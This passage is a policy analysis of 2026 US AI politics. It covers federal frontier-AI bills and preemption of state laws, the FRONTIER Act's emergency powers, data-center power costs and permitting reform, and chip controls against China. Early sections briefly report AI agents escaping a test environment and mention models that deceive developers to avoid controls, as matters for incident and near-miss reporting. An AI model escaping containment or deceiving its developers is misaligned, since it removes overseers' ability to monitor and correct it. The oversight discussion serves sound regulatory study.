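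Under the federal draft, New York would have lost its shorter deadline but gained a definition of an incident that was broader in one respect. The draft did not require an incident to cause injury or property loss, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would therefore have been more likely to count than under California's law. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to avoid controls, which state laws cover.

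**Protecting children from chatbots.** A state law that makes a chatbot company check users' ages or show a crisis hotline would probably survive federal preemption, because the company can do both after the model is finished. A law that forbids any chatbot capable of encouraging suicide is much harder to classify. A filter might block most such messages, but if only retraining could meet the standard, the law would in effect regulate model development.

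The draft's supporters thought states would keep enough power here. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children." Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules on what a chatbot is capable of saying always concern training. Bullock thought the draft might or might not override Idaho's chatbot law, but would almost certainly override a Texas law that forbids developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material. But Trahan's office said general laws against such material would remain.

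**Preventing discrimination in hiring.** A state civil-rights law that forbids biased hiring by any method would remain in force because it applies to everyone. A rule requiring employers to tell applicants when AI has ranked them would also remain in force. A requirement that developers test hiring software for bias before selling it would probably be preempted, because that is a pre-deployment evaluation. Bullock thought SB 189, the narrower replacement for Colorado's 2024 act, would almost certainly be preempted too.

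An applicant unfairly denied a job could still sue under the general law but might have trouble proving the case, because a court can order a developer to hand over test results only if someone ran the tests. This is the strongest part of the criticism by Americans for Responsible Innovation, because it applies even if courts read the draft as narrowly as Trahan's office did.

The draft therefore went well beyond frontier safety. Trahan had negotiated for a national version of SB 53. If Bullock is right, her concessions included letting the draft override a set of state laws on children and employment without replacing them.

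### Why the Democratic commission rejected the draft

Trahan's Democratic partners presented the draft as a starting point. Peters, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, said the draft would not address every issue but was "an encouraging first step," according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). He wanted feedback from the people affected by it. Subramanyam said Congress had to start a bipartisan conversation and work faster.

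In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy thanked the sponsors for their bipartisan effort but wrote that they could not support the draft. According to Roll Call, they also said that many unions, civil-society groups and companies they had consulted agreed it could not serve as "the basis for productive dialogue." The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the draft's preemption of state laws.

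Lieu later explained the decision at a press conference, saying the proposal would not work because "there's a lot of issues it does not cover," according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He also told reporters that members have to build a consensus in Congress to pass a bill, and that Trahan had not done so.

The complaint about coverage is reasonable if Congress is likely to pass only one large AI law for many years. It is a weak objection to the frontier provisions, which went further than anything the commission had published. Bullock asked which bill did meet the moment if this one didn't. The complaint about consensus was accurate, but the commission's own statement made consensus harder to reach.

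Lieu was willing to work with Obernolte. The two had led the House AI task force and introduced a joint package based on its recommendations (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps. Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). But by June 2026 House Democrats were preparing their own AI agenda for the November elections, and they had little reason to let Republicans share the credit for a law. Republican leaders were also unenthusiastic. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but looked to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

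Members of the New Democrat Coalition were also divided, with Peters and Gottheimer on opposite sides. Lofgren did not sign the co-chairs' statement, so the rejection does not prove that she had given up her 2024 view that frontier AI is a federal responsibility.

### The FRONTIER Act

On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, the administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. It did so under export controls, which govern sales of sensitive technology to foreigners. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Without a law for frontier AI, officials had used powers designed for other purposes, and the company had no established way to contest the decision.

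On July 23, the week news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, the same six House members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the safety rules, reduced the preemption of state law and added a power to stop a dangerous model. Peters said the process had worked as he intended, because critics had helped produce "a better bill." Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

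The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the new terms, which differ from the June draft as follows:

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
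| Outside checks | Audit and risk assessment every six months | Yearly audit for large developers; continuous risk assessment for the very largest |
| Emergency orders | None | 45 days at first; then 90 days, renewable |
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| State laws protecting minors | Uncertain | Preserved |
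| End of preemption | After three years | No end date in the summary |

A middle tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. They must publish safety plans and have yearly audits. This tier partly fixes the weakness of the revenue test in the New York and California laws. A company that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million would be in the middle tier, but New York's main duties would not apply to it.

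The narrower preemption changes the outcome for two of the three state laws above. The federal incident-reporting duty would still replace New York's. But the chatbot rule would survive because it protects minors, and the hiring rule would survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk. This is close to what Bullock had called "a very reasonable compromise," in which states give up only the kinds of rule that Congress replaces.

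States would still lose some powers. The Senate in Massachusetts, Trahan's own state, passed an evaluation requirement that looks like the kind of independent verification the FRONTIER Act reserves for the federal government. If the bill really has no end date, states would lose these powers indefinitely, whereas under the June draft they would have regained them in three years.

Under the new emergency power, the Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the company could then go to court. A private assessor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would rule out some improvised actions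 like the one against Fable 5.

An abundance liberal could accept much of this design, because it requires no permission to release a model and each order lapses unless officials justify it again. It is less clear that the assessors' standard is strict enough. A company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the right comparison in principle, but a private assessor hired by the developer would have to make it without an agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk. The developer also collects a large share of the benefits, unlike most of the people exposed to the risk.

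In December 2026 Trahan followed the bill with a plan for evaluators embedded in AI companies, reports of near misses and orders to pause. In aviation, pilots report near misses, which are errors that could have caused a crash but didn't. Similar reports in AI would let officials learn about a model that tried to escape its test environment and failed, an attempt that ordinary incident reports might omit. Embedded evaluators could notice such an attempt themselves, without relying on the company to disclose it. The plan went well beyond SB 53, the law her June draft had mostly copied.

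### What Democratic control changes in January 2027

As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees. Like all unfinished bills, it expires when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The two committees are Energy and Commerce, where Pallone is the senior Democrat, and Science, where Lofgren is. The senior member of the new majority usually becomes chair, so Pallone and Lofgren, who both sit on the Democratic commission, are in line to decide whether Trahan's bill gets a hearing. Lieu promised in June that the commission would give Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' House leader, a framework by the end of 2026 for use once the party was in control. Lieu will have to show that the framework covers the issues he accused Trahan of leaving out.

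In July, Lieu said he could not name a single law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues' lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). He overlooked the Take It Down Act's rules on deepfakes, but he was right that they had passed no law on frontier safety. From January, when the new Democratic majority takes office, voters can reasonably ask House Democrats which AI guardrails they have passed. Wilkins reported four days after the election that the party was already preparing bills (*New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, 2026).

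The clearest effect of Democratic control is to protect state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to attach a moratorium on these laws to the budget and defense bills, which Congress could hardly avoid passing. Republicans will no longer decide what goes into such bills, so a moratorium with no federal rules in return has little chance of passing.

Passing a federal safety law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house. Democrats will therefore need Republican support, and Republicans are likely to ask for preemption again. The FRONTIER Act is a plausible starting point for negotiations, since its Republican sponsors have accepted much less preemption than the 2025 moratorium contained. If the commission refuses any limit on state law, it may produce a stronger bill that Trump will not sign.

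Some Democrats may be content to wait for a federal law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, and California is considering much stricter rules, so frontier developers will face more regulation even if Congress does nothing. But no state can negotiate with foreign governments or draw on the intelligence agencies, and until Congress passes a law, decisions like the one on Fable 5 will remain with the president's officials.

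## Why did they back data centers, and how much of that support lasted?

While Congress argued about AI models, states and towns were deciding whether to accept new data centers. In 2025, several growth-minded Democratic governors competed for them. A year later, most of those governors would accept a data center only if it paid for its own power and the neighbors agreed. Faster approval of power plants and power lines, the abundance movement's older cause, became federal law in December 2026, although most Democrats in Congress voted against it.

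### The case for building

Jasmine Sun, who had discussed *Abundance* with Kelsey Piper, spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan in 2026 asking people why they opposed data centers. She told Silver (2026), in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, that she also heard arguments for them. Construction takes two to six years and employs from about 500 people to several thousand, though Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, needed up to 10,000. The pay is good, and people in the building trades told Sun their apprenticeship programs had doubled in size.

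Once built, a data center may need only about 50 workers. Electricians can move on to the next site, but that doesn't help the town, so Sun concluded that the main benefit to a community is tax revenue rather than jobs. That weakens the case for the tax breaks many states offered, because a state that waives taxes to win a project gives up part of that benefit.

The national argument for building data centers in the United States is that if American companies put them in the United Arab Emirates, where gas is plentiful, a foreign government gains power over computing capacity the American economy depends on. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* describes a simpler argument some politicians made, that if somebody was going to build the technology anyway, it might as well help their own constituents and local unions.

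Derek Thompson also backed data centers because he hoped that AI's energy demands could be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy," as he put it on a podcast with the investor Reid Hoffman. Clean energy projects had waited years for permits, and their supporters had never had enough political strength to change the rules. AI companies are rich and impatient, and they need enormous amounts of electricity. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the abundance movement, quotes Thompson's remark as evidence that the movement serves the industry, but he was describing a bargain in which the country would accept the data centers in return for a cleaner and larger grid. He also found it depressing that the White House was trying to gut the Inflation Reduction Act, President Biden's climate law, which subsidized clean energy.

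### Permits, grid connections and electricity rates

A data center developer deals with several governments. The town or county decides whether its zoning allows the building, usually after a public hearing. A state or local agency issues air permits for backup generators and on-site gas turbines. Federal agencies are involved mainly when a project uses federal land or money, or needs a federal permit to build in a wetland. In those cases, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an environmental review. If the review requires a full environmental impact statement, that takes 2.4 years on average, according to the *Energy Plan* from Senator Gallego's office (2025).

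Many data centers on private land never need a long federal review. These reviews matter more for the interstate power lines, pipelines and wind farms that might supply the data centers. A politician can therefore support faster federal permits and still let a county refuse a data center.

The developer also needs electricity, and usually approaches the utility before almost anyone else. The utility's engineers work out whether existing lines, transformers and power plants can serve the site when demand is highest. If not, somebody has to build more. A new power plant often waits years for its own grid connection, so a data center can be ready long before the plant meant to supply it.

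A regulated electric utility bases its rates on what it spends on fuel, wages and repairs, plus the cost of its investments and a permitted profit on them. A state commission reviews the total and decides how much of it households, shops and factories must each pay. Specialists call this division cost allocation, and most of the argument about data centers and power bills is about it.

A utility can easily charge a data center for a substation that serves only that data center. Charging it for a long-distance power line is harder, because the line may also make the supply more reliable for everyone else. Utilities have traditionally spread the cost of such lines over all their customers. This seemed fair when demand grew slowly and came from everyone, but it seems much less fair when a line is needed because of one company's data center.

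### An illustration: who pays for a 1-gigawatt site

A hypothetical data center that can draw 1 gigawatt and uses 80 percent of that on average would consume about 7 terawatt-hours a year (1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 7,008 gigawatt-hours). That would supply about 670,000 homes if each used 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

Suppose also that the utility has 3 million customers and has to upgrade its grid for the site, at a cost of $100 million a year.

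| Who pays | Effect on each customer's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| All customers share the cost equally | About $33 more |
| The site pays 38 percent | About $21 more |
| The site pays the full cost | No change |
| The site pays the full cost and $30 million toward the existing grid | $10 less |

The second row uses a real estimate. Gioino cites Cornell researchers who found that data center operators pay only about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. The last row shows the outcome supporters promise. A utility has to maintain its existing lines anyway, so a large new customer that helps pay for them can lower everyone else's bills.

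A rule that the data center must pay for the upgrade does not always protect other customers. A utility might recover the cost over 30 years. If the company closes the site after ten, other customers could owe the remaining $2 billion, unless the company paid in advance or signed a contract that requires it to keep paying after the site closes.

The other cost comes through the wholesale market, where utilities buy power. A large new buyer can push up the price for everybody in the region. If the price rises by a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, each of those homes pays about $10 more a year, even if the data center paid for all the grid equipment it needed. A Bloomberg analysis that Gioino cites found that wholesale prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. That is the extreme case, and wholesale power is only part of a household bill, but a data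 center that pays for its grid connection may still raise other customers' bills.

### From recruitment to conditions

Several governors changed their terms for data centers in the same month. In its February 22 newsletter, Axios (2026) described Democrats as "suddenly retreating" from data centers they had recently tried to attract.

J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed tax breaks for data centers in 2019, before the AI boom, and Chicago became one of the country's largest data center hubs. In February 2026 he proposed suspending the tax breaks for two years, and by August he had revoked them.

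Josh Shapiro had declared in 2025 that Pennsylvania was "all in on AI" and promoted a $20 billion investment by Amazon. In his February budget address he called for more oversight and told residents he shared their concerns. By August his administration was criticizing "irresponsible" data centers.

Wes Moore of Maryland had come closest to following the abundance program. In 2024 he signed a bill that removed obstacles to building data centers, and he later vetoed a bill to study their effects. In February 2026 he announced guidelines that a project must meet to win his support. He might have had better information when he wrote them if he had signed the study bill.

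Axios did not name Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, who had courted AI companies as Shapiro did. But opinion in her state turned against data centers. Protesters fought one in Saline Township, and Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate, called for a one-year pause on new data centers. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who said that "people really effing hate data centers."

Andy Beshear of Kentucky stated the new position most clearly when he told Axios that developers should cover the full cost of their power, contribute fairly in taxes and win the community's support. Moore, Pritzker and Shapiro were making similar demands while they ran for reelection that year. Beshear was not up for reelection but was considering a run for president.

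An abundance liberal can easily accept that data center companies should pay for their power and pay taxes. These conditions make a company bear the costs it causes, and a project worth building should be able to cover them. Community approval is harder to accept because it gives neighbors the kind of veto that Klein and Thompson wrote their book against. It could also rule out data centers in most of the country, since few communities will embrace one if about 70 percent of people oppose having one near them.

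### What the 2028 contenders said

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona took up permitting early. His December 2025 energy plan would speed up approvals for renewable energy and set clear timelines for oil and gas pipelines, according to Axios' *Gallego launches cost-focused energy plan amid 2028 chatter* (2025). The plan put lower bills ahead of climate change, which many Democrats had made their main energy theme in the 2020 campaign.

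In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they supported a pause on data centers, and about half did not reply. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, gave the answer closest to abundance thinking. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said. He wanted to use the time to plan for the country's energy needs, reform permitting and make the largest technology companies pay for upgrades to the energy system. But he still accepted a pause, which someone who wanted data centers built quickly would have rejected in 2025.

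Other contenders focused on costs or consent. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey supported a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. A spokesperson for Mark Kelly of Arizona said there should be no data centers "in communities that don't want them." Only Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, who had changed his position, supported a pause. Khanna limited his to three states and had also introduced a resolution on communities' rights. Cohen (2026) contrasts that resolution with Ocasio-Cortez's national bill in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*.

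### Pauses, national and local

Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders announced that bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, on March 25, 2026. It would immediately halt AI data centers nationwide until national safeguards were in place. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Senator Sanders's office, 2026), the safeguards would have to make AI safe and effective, share its economic gains with workers, and prevent higher power prices and environmental damage. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

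A data center developer could meet the last of these conditions by paying for power and controlling pollution, but not the first two. The bill uses construction as leverage over the whole AI industry, and Sanders's office described it as a way to slow AI development.

The bill is a blunt safety measure. Companies train frontier models in data centers that already exist, and the bill would not have required tests of those models. It would have blocked new data centers whether they were used to answer customers' questions or to train dangerous systems. But adding computing power is one of the main ways companies make models more capable, so a long halt would probably have slowed them. The bill included the export ban because companies that could not build at home would otherwise have built abroad.

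Local pauses came from different worries and spread faster. By March, more than 100 communities had enacted one, and legislators or officials in 12 states were pursuing statewide versions. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York then imposed a statewide freeze of up to a year on permits for new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud and AI companies use. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new grid connections until officials completed an audit.

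A pause gives a state time to write rules on who pays, which is what Emanuel wanted. It does little to reduce the total number of data centers if companies move blocked projects to places that will accept them, as Gioino expects. Each town that refuses makes the remaining ones more attractive to developers, unless those towns start refusing too.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers." In 2025, a Democrat had won the Virginia legislative district that includes part of Loudoun County, where data centers are most concentrated, by tying the Republican incumbent to them. Democrats also won two seats on Georgia's utility commission that year amid anger about power bills, their first statewide victories of that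 kind in decades, according to The New Republic.

### What the polls asked

Polls on data centers seem to contradict one another until one compares the questions.

| Pollster | When reported | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | Early 2026 | Data centers in general | 37% support, 28% oppose, 28% neither |
| Heatmap | Early 2026 | Building a data center | 44% support |
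| Gallup | March 2026 | A data center in your area | 71% oppose |
| Gallup | March 2026 | A nuclear plant in your area | 53% oppose |
| Fox News | August 2026 | An AI data center in your community | 70% oppose |

The difference between 37 percent and about 30 percent in the table is not evidence of a fall in support, because people commonly accept something in general but object to having it nearby. A question that Morning Consult repeated gives better evidence of change. In October 2025, opponents of a ban on building data centers outnumbered supporters by two percentage points, but in November supporters of a ban led by five.

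The most useful result is Gallup's finding that opposition to a data center was 18 points higher than opposition to a nuclear plant. If people simply disliked large projects, they should object to a nuclear plant at least as much. Sun's reporting suggests why they don't. People in Wisconsin and Michigan could see what an auto plant was for because they needed cars, but they were not sure they needed AI or whom a data center would serve.

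Sun heard little about AI itself unless she asked. Residents were mostly angry at local officials, who they felt had sold out to a large corporation. This supports Matthew Yglesias's February argument that opposition to data centers was largely about local effects. It also means the ballot measures are poor evidence of what voters think about licensing frontier models. Beshear's conditions would not prevent a company from training a dangerous model.

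### Do data centers disprove the abundance argument?

The New Republic used the data center boom to dispute the claim that America can't build. Its more serious criticism was that abundance writers blame delay on public meetings, air-quality standards and lawsuits, the same procedures residents had used to block or delay tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centers.

The magazine's main example is Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI started operating a data center without going through the permitting process. The site polluted an area that already had bad air. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some members of the City Council knew nothing about the company's operations. A permit would have required xAI to disclose its emissions before it released them.

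Secrecy was common elsewhere too. Developers often negotiated with several towns at once, and confidentiality agreements stopped the towns from comparing offers. The agreements also kept farmers from learning who wanted their land and asking for more money. Officials who had signed could not correct false rumors. Sun, for instance, thought much of the concern about water was exaggerated, because she roughly estimated that the proposed sites would use about as much as neighboring golf courses. Even supporters of the projects told her they regretted the agreements, and Microsoft has stopped using them.

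The data center fights also weaken Thompson's argument that the objectors at council meetings are an unrepresentative minority. When 70 percent of people oppose a project and voters reject such projects at the polls, the objectors speak for the majority. Abundance liberals can still argue that a town's vote leaves out people elsewhere who would benefit, but that argument is weaker when the benefit is cheaper computing than when it is housing.

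Their better reply is that electricity and the lines to carry it are scarcer than data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Barriers to Building* estimates that the country must build 70 to 125 gigawatts of clean energy a year to meet growing demand, keep costs down and approach its climate goals. The record, set in 2024, is 50 gigawatts. Transmission capacity must more than double within regions and more than quadruple between them by 2035. Data centers could use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, according to a projection that Cohen cites.

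The New Republic's own evidence partly supports this reply. Developers who can't get enough power from the grid increasingly generate it on site, and more than three-quarters of the on-site power they are adding comes from natural gas. Companies can build a data center quickly because it needs few federal approvals, but the clean power that would reduce the harm to neighbors has to go through a much slower approval process. On this view, neighbors breathe exhaust partly because hearings or lawsuits brought by other people delayed power lines.

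This reply explains the shortage, but it doesn't justify removing the protections that Memphis residents needed. A government can approve a power line faster and still enforce an air permit. An abundance liberal who wants both has to say which procedures prevent harm and which only cause delay, and the movement's general complaint about veto points doesn't make that distinction.

### The permitting law

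A permitting bill tested Thompson's hope at the end of 2026. Two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, wrote it with two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse. According to Treisman's *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (2026), they unveiled it on September 30 and the Senate passed it on November 19. President Trump signed it on December 3 as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

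The law limits the scope and length of federal environmental reviews. It also gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines and protects permits that agencies have already issued (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). Renewable energy companies wanted that protection because the administration had been obstructing their projects. Opponents will have 150 days to sue, down from five years, and only if they took part in the formal comment process (Inquisitr, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*, 2026).

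Early comment followed by a firm deadline is close to what Sun and Piper had discussed for housing. This approach works only if people know about a project in time to comment, but the nondisclosure agreements in data center deals had often prevented that.

Inquisitr reported that the law also requires new data centers to have plans to pay for the generation and transmission they need, or to build their own power sources. Whitehouse went further, saying that the law would "end data center free-loading" by current sites as well as future ones. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) described a duty to pay for grid connections. These are different obligations. In the illustration above, a company could pay for its connection and still leave other customers with a share of the cost of a distant power line and a higher wholesale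 price. Federal agencies must now write the details, and Geman expects companies to lobby hard over them.

The law split Democrats more sharply than any AI bill had. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 with the support of Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The House passed it 249 to 176, but Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries opposed it and only 46 Democrats voted for it. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes a fight that set unions and the clean energy industry against environmental and tribal groups.

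Jeffries and his deputies agreed that the country urgently needed permitting reform, but objected that the law gutted NEPA, weakened tribal sovereignty and did not guarantee that the administration would approve low-carbon projects. Other Democrats who voted no wanted to wait a few weeks until their party controlled Congress and could get better terms. But they would still have needed Republican votes and Trump's signature, so it is hard to know how much better those terms would have been.

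Abundance organizations treated the law as their own achievement. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that had asked for faster permits to power AI, called it "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet" in *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Political Wire's *Abundance by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson* quotes a Politico report that the movement was taking a "victory lap."

Thompson was right that rising demand for power could help a permitting law through Congress, though AI was not the only cause, since business groups had lobbied for such a law for years. But he wanted permitting reform for clean energy, and this law speeds up gas pipelines too. Jason Grumet, who heads a clean power trade group, expects that major projects that used to need six to eight years for permits could get them in two or three. Grumet's members benefit from the law, and his forecast assumes that the agencies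 cooperate. The administration has blocked wind projects, and officials could still reject them after a faster review.

### The next round of proposals

Abundance groups have been preparing energy policies for the next Democratic president. In April 2026 the Inclusive Abundance Initiative said it would commission papers on energy, housing and other subjects for a 2028 program called "The Abundance Agenda," according to Axios' *New group plots 2028 "Abundance" agenda* (2026). One contributor is Nicholas Bagley, the critic of procedure and Whitmer's former chief legal counsel. The group's founder, Derek Kaufman, wants the program to appeal to the party's left as well as its center, and its advisers include people from the progressive Roosevelt Institute.

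The Build America Caucus, the bipartisan abundance caucus in the House, has more specific goals. *The Build More Agenda* proposes to double the capacity of existing power lines and connect new energy projects years sooner. Adding capacity to existing lines is a good place to begin because a utility can often replace old wires without finding a new route across anyone's land.

Jane Flegal of the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, wants to use AI companies' money directly. In September 2026, she and Roberts discussed the case for an infrastructure fund in *Building a big, abundant, clean grid* (Roberts, 2026) and asked why governors weren't using money from the largest data center companies to strengthen the grid. Beshear's rule that a company should pay for all its own power protects other customers from new costs, but a fund that also paid for shared power lines would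 give them something in return for the data center, as Thompson's bargain was supposed to do.

Community consent remains the hardest part of each of these plans. The House caucus promises to put every major federal energy permit online "where you can watch it get approved." That would help residents follow a project, but the wording implies approval and offers little to those who want the agency to reject it.

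## How did competition with China shape their case?

Growth-minded Democrats have invoked China both for and against rules on frontier AI. Josh Shapiro talked of beating China while he was courting AI companies in 2025. In September 2026, 29 House Democrats asked the Trump administration to talk with China about AI's dangers. Politicians often run together three arguments about China, although these lead to different laws:

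- The competitiveness argument is that safety rules slow American companies and help Chinese ones catch up.
- The chip-control argument is that limits on selling advanced chips to China preserve an American lead, which leaves time to make AI safe.
- The shared-danger argument is that a dangerous model could hurt both countries wherever it came from, so they should make agreements they can enforce.

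| Argument | What it implies for frontier rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Few rules, or one light federal law | American companies stay ahead under safety laws, and Chinese gains have other causes |
| Chip controls | The country can afford careful testing while its lead lasts | Chinese companies keep up without the chips, or American companies use the lead only to race one another |
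| Shared danger | Rules that both countries adopt and can check | Neither country can detect cheating, or Chinese leaders do not believe in the danger |

### Do safety rules help China catch up?

Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo brought up the American lead over China in their August 2024 letter against California's SB 1047. The reasoning is that compliance takes staff and time, and a company that delays its work loses ground to rivals that don't.

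How much of its lead the United States loses depends on what the rules delay. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If a review holds back one finished model for two months while its developer works on the next, the developer loses sales but keeps most of its technical lead. If the rules make every generation take a month longer to develop, Chinese companies catch up after six generations. A law that requires safety plans and incident reports is unlikely to slow development that much, but a slow licensing office could.

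This calculation assumes that Chinese companies advance independently, which is only partly true. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A developer can extract these capabilities by sending an American model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If Chinese companies depend on such copying, delaying the release of an American model also delays them.

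Lori Trahan has cited California's SB 53 to disprove the competitiveness argument. Eleven months after the law took effect, the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. This is good evidence against the claim that any frontier safety law would make the United States lose its lead, but much weaker evidence about laws stricter than SB 53, which is a transparency law.

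Chinese companies have had more success winning American customers. Many American businesses now use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It attributes the trend to low cost, easy customization and "near-frontier performance," and to the lack of an American open-weight model that can compete on price and quality.

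State safety laws explain little of the shortage of American open models. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that the bill would stop American companies from releasing such models, but the shortage developed even though Newsom vetoed it. The committee chairs grouped their recommendations under five headings. The first was building an American alternative, and none was relaxing safety rules. An abundance liberal could readily support the first recommendation, since it would respond to cheap foreign models by increasing the supply of American ones.

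The spread of these models does reveal a limit of laws like SB 53. California can penalize a developer in San Francisco for failing to follow its safety plan, but would have trouble penalizing one in Hangzhou whose model is already on thousands of American computers. A strict law could make customers less safe if it pushed them from American models to Chinese ones with weaker safeguards. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by also setting rules for businesses that use powerful models in sensitive work, whoever developed them.

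### Chip controls before the Nvidia affair

Developers need advanced chips to train large models, run experiments and serve customers. The United States began restricting sales of the best ones to China in 2022. Several bills in 2025 and early 2026 would have tightened these controls, and centrist Democrats helped write and pass some of them:

- The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Foster of Illinois introduced in May 2025 with Republican Bill Huizenga, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Its first cosponsors included Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer.
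- The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, would make chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law.
- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.
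- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that same month by 42 votes to 2, so at most two of its Democrats voted no.

Members' votes on chip controls are weak evidence of what they thought of rules for American developers. Lieu and Gottheimer supported chip controls but rejected the Great American AI Act. A member who opposed every domestic safety law could still support chip controls to keep the chips from China's military.

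Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, has long made the main argument against the controls. He says that if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they will build their own and stop depending on American technology. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026), a November 2026 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China's government wants control of the whole AI supply chain, from chips to applications. That finding weakens Huang's argument, because if China intends to replace American chips anyway, selling it more of them may not keep it dependent for long.

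Even chip controls that worked perfectly would not make AI safer by themselves. They would give American companies extra time, which the companies could use to test their models or to race one another. Anyone who defends the controls as a way to gain time for safety therefore needs a second policy that makes companies use the time for safety.

### How the Nvidia affair changed the argument about chips

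In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after news broke of his affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is at the center of allegations that middlemen have been sending Nvidia's chips to China. Hanson (2026) reports in *Ro Khanna calls for Howard Lutnick impeachment over Nvidia scandal* that American officials disagree about whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence.

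The Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist only on November 23, after lawmakers of both parties had demanded action. On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, an idea he had played down for more than a year. He did not believe Megaspeed was responsible and maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, according to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

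Democrats had been debating which chips American companies should be allowed to sell. After the affair, they talked much more about who had failed to enforce the rules and whether anyone had paid for favorable treatment. CBS News, citing four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement office, reported on December 3 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and a senior deputy had repeatedly blocked inquiries into suspected smuggling. Lutnick called the report "Fake News!" That evening, Ro Khanna called for Lutnick's impeachment, though he did not say whether he would file charges.

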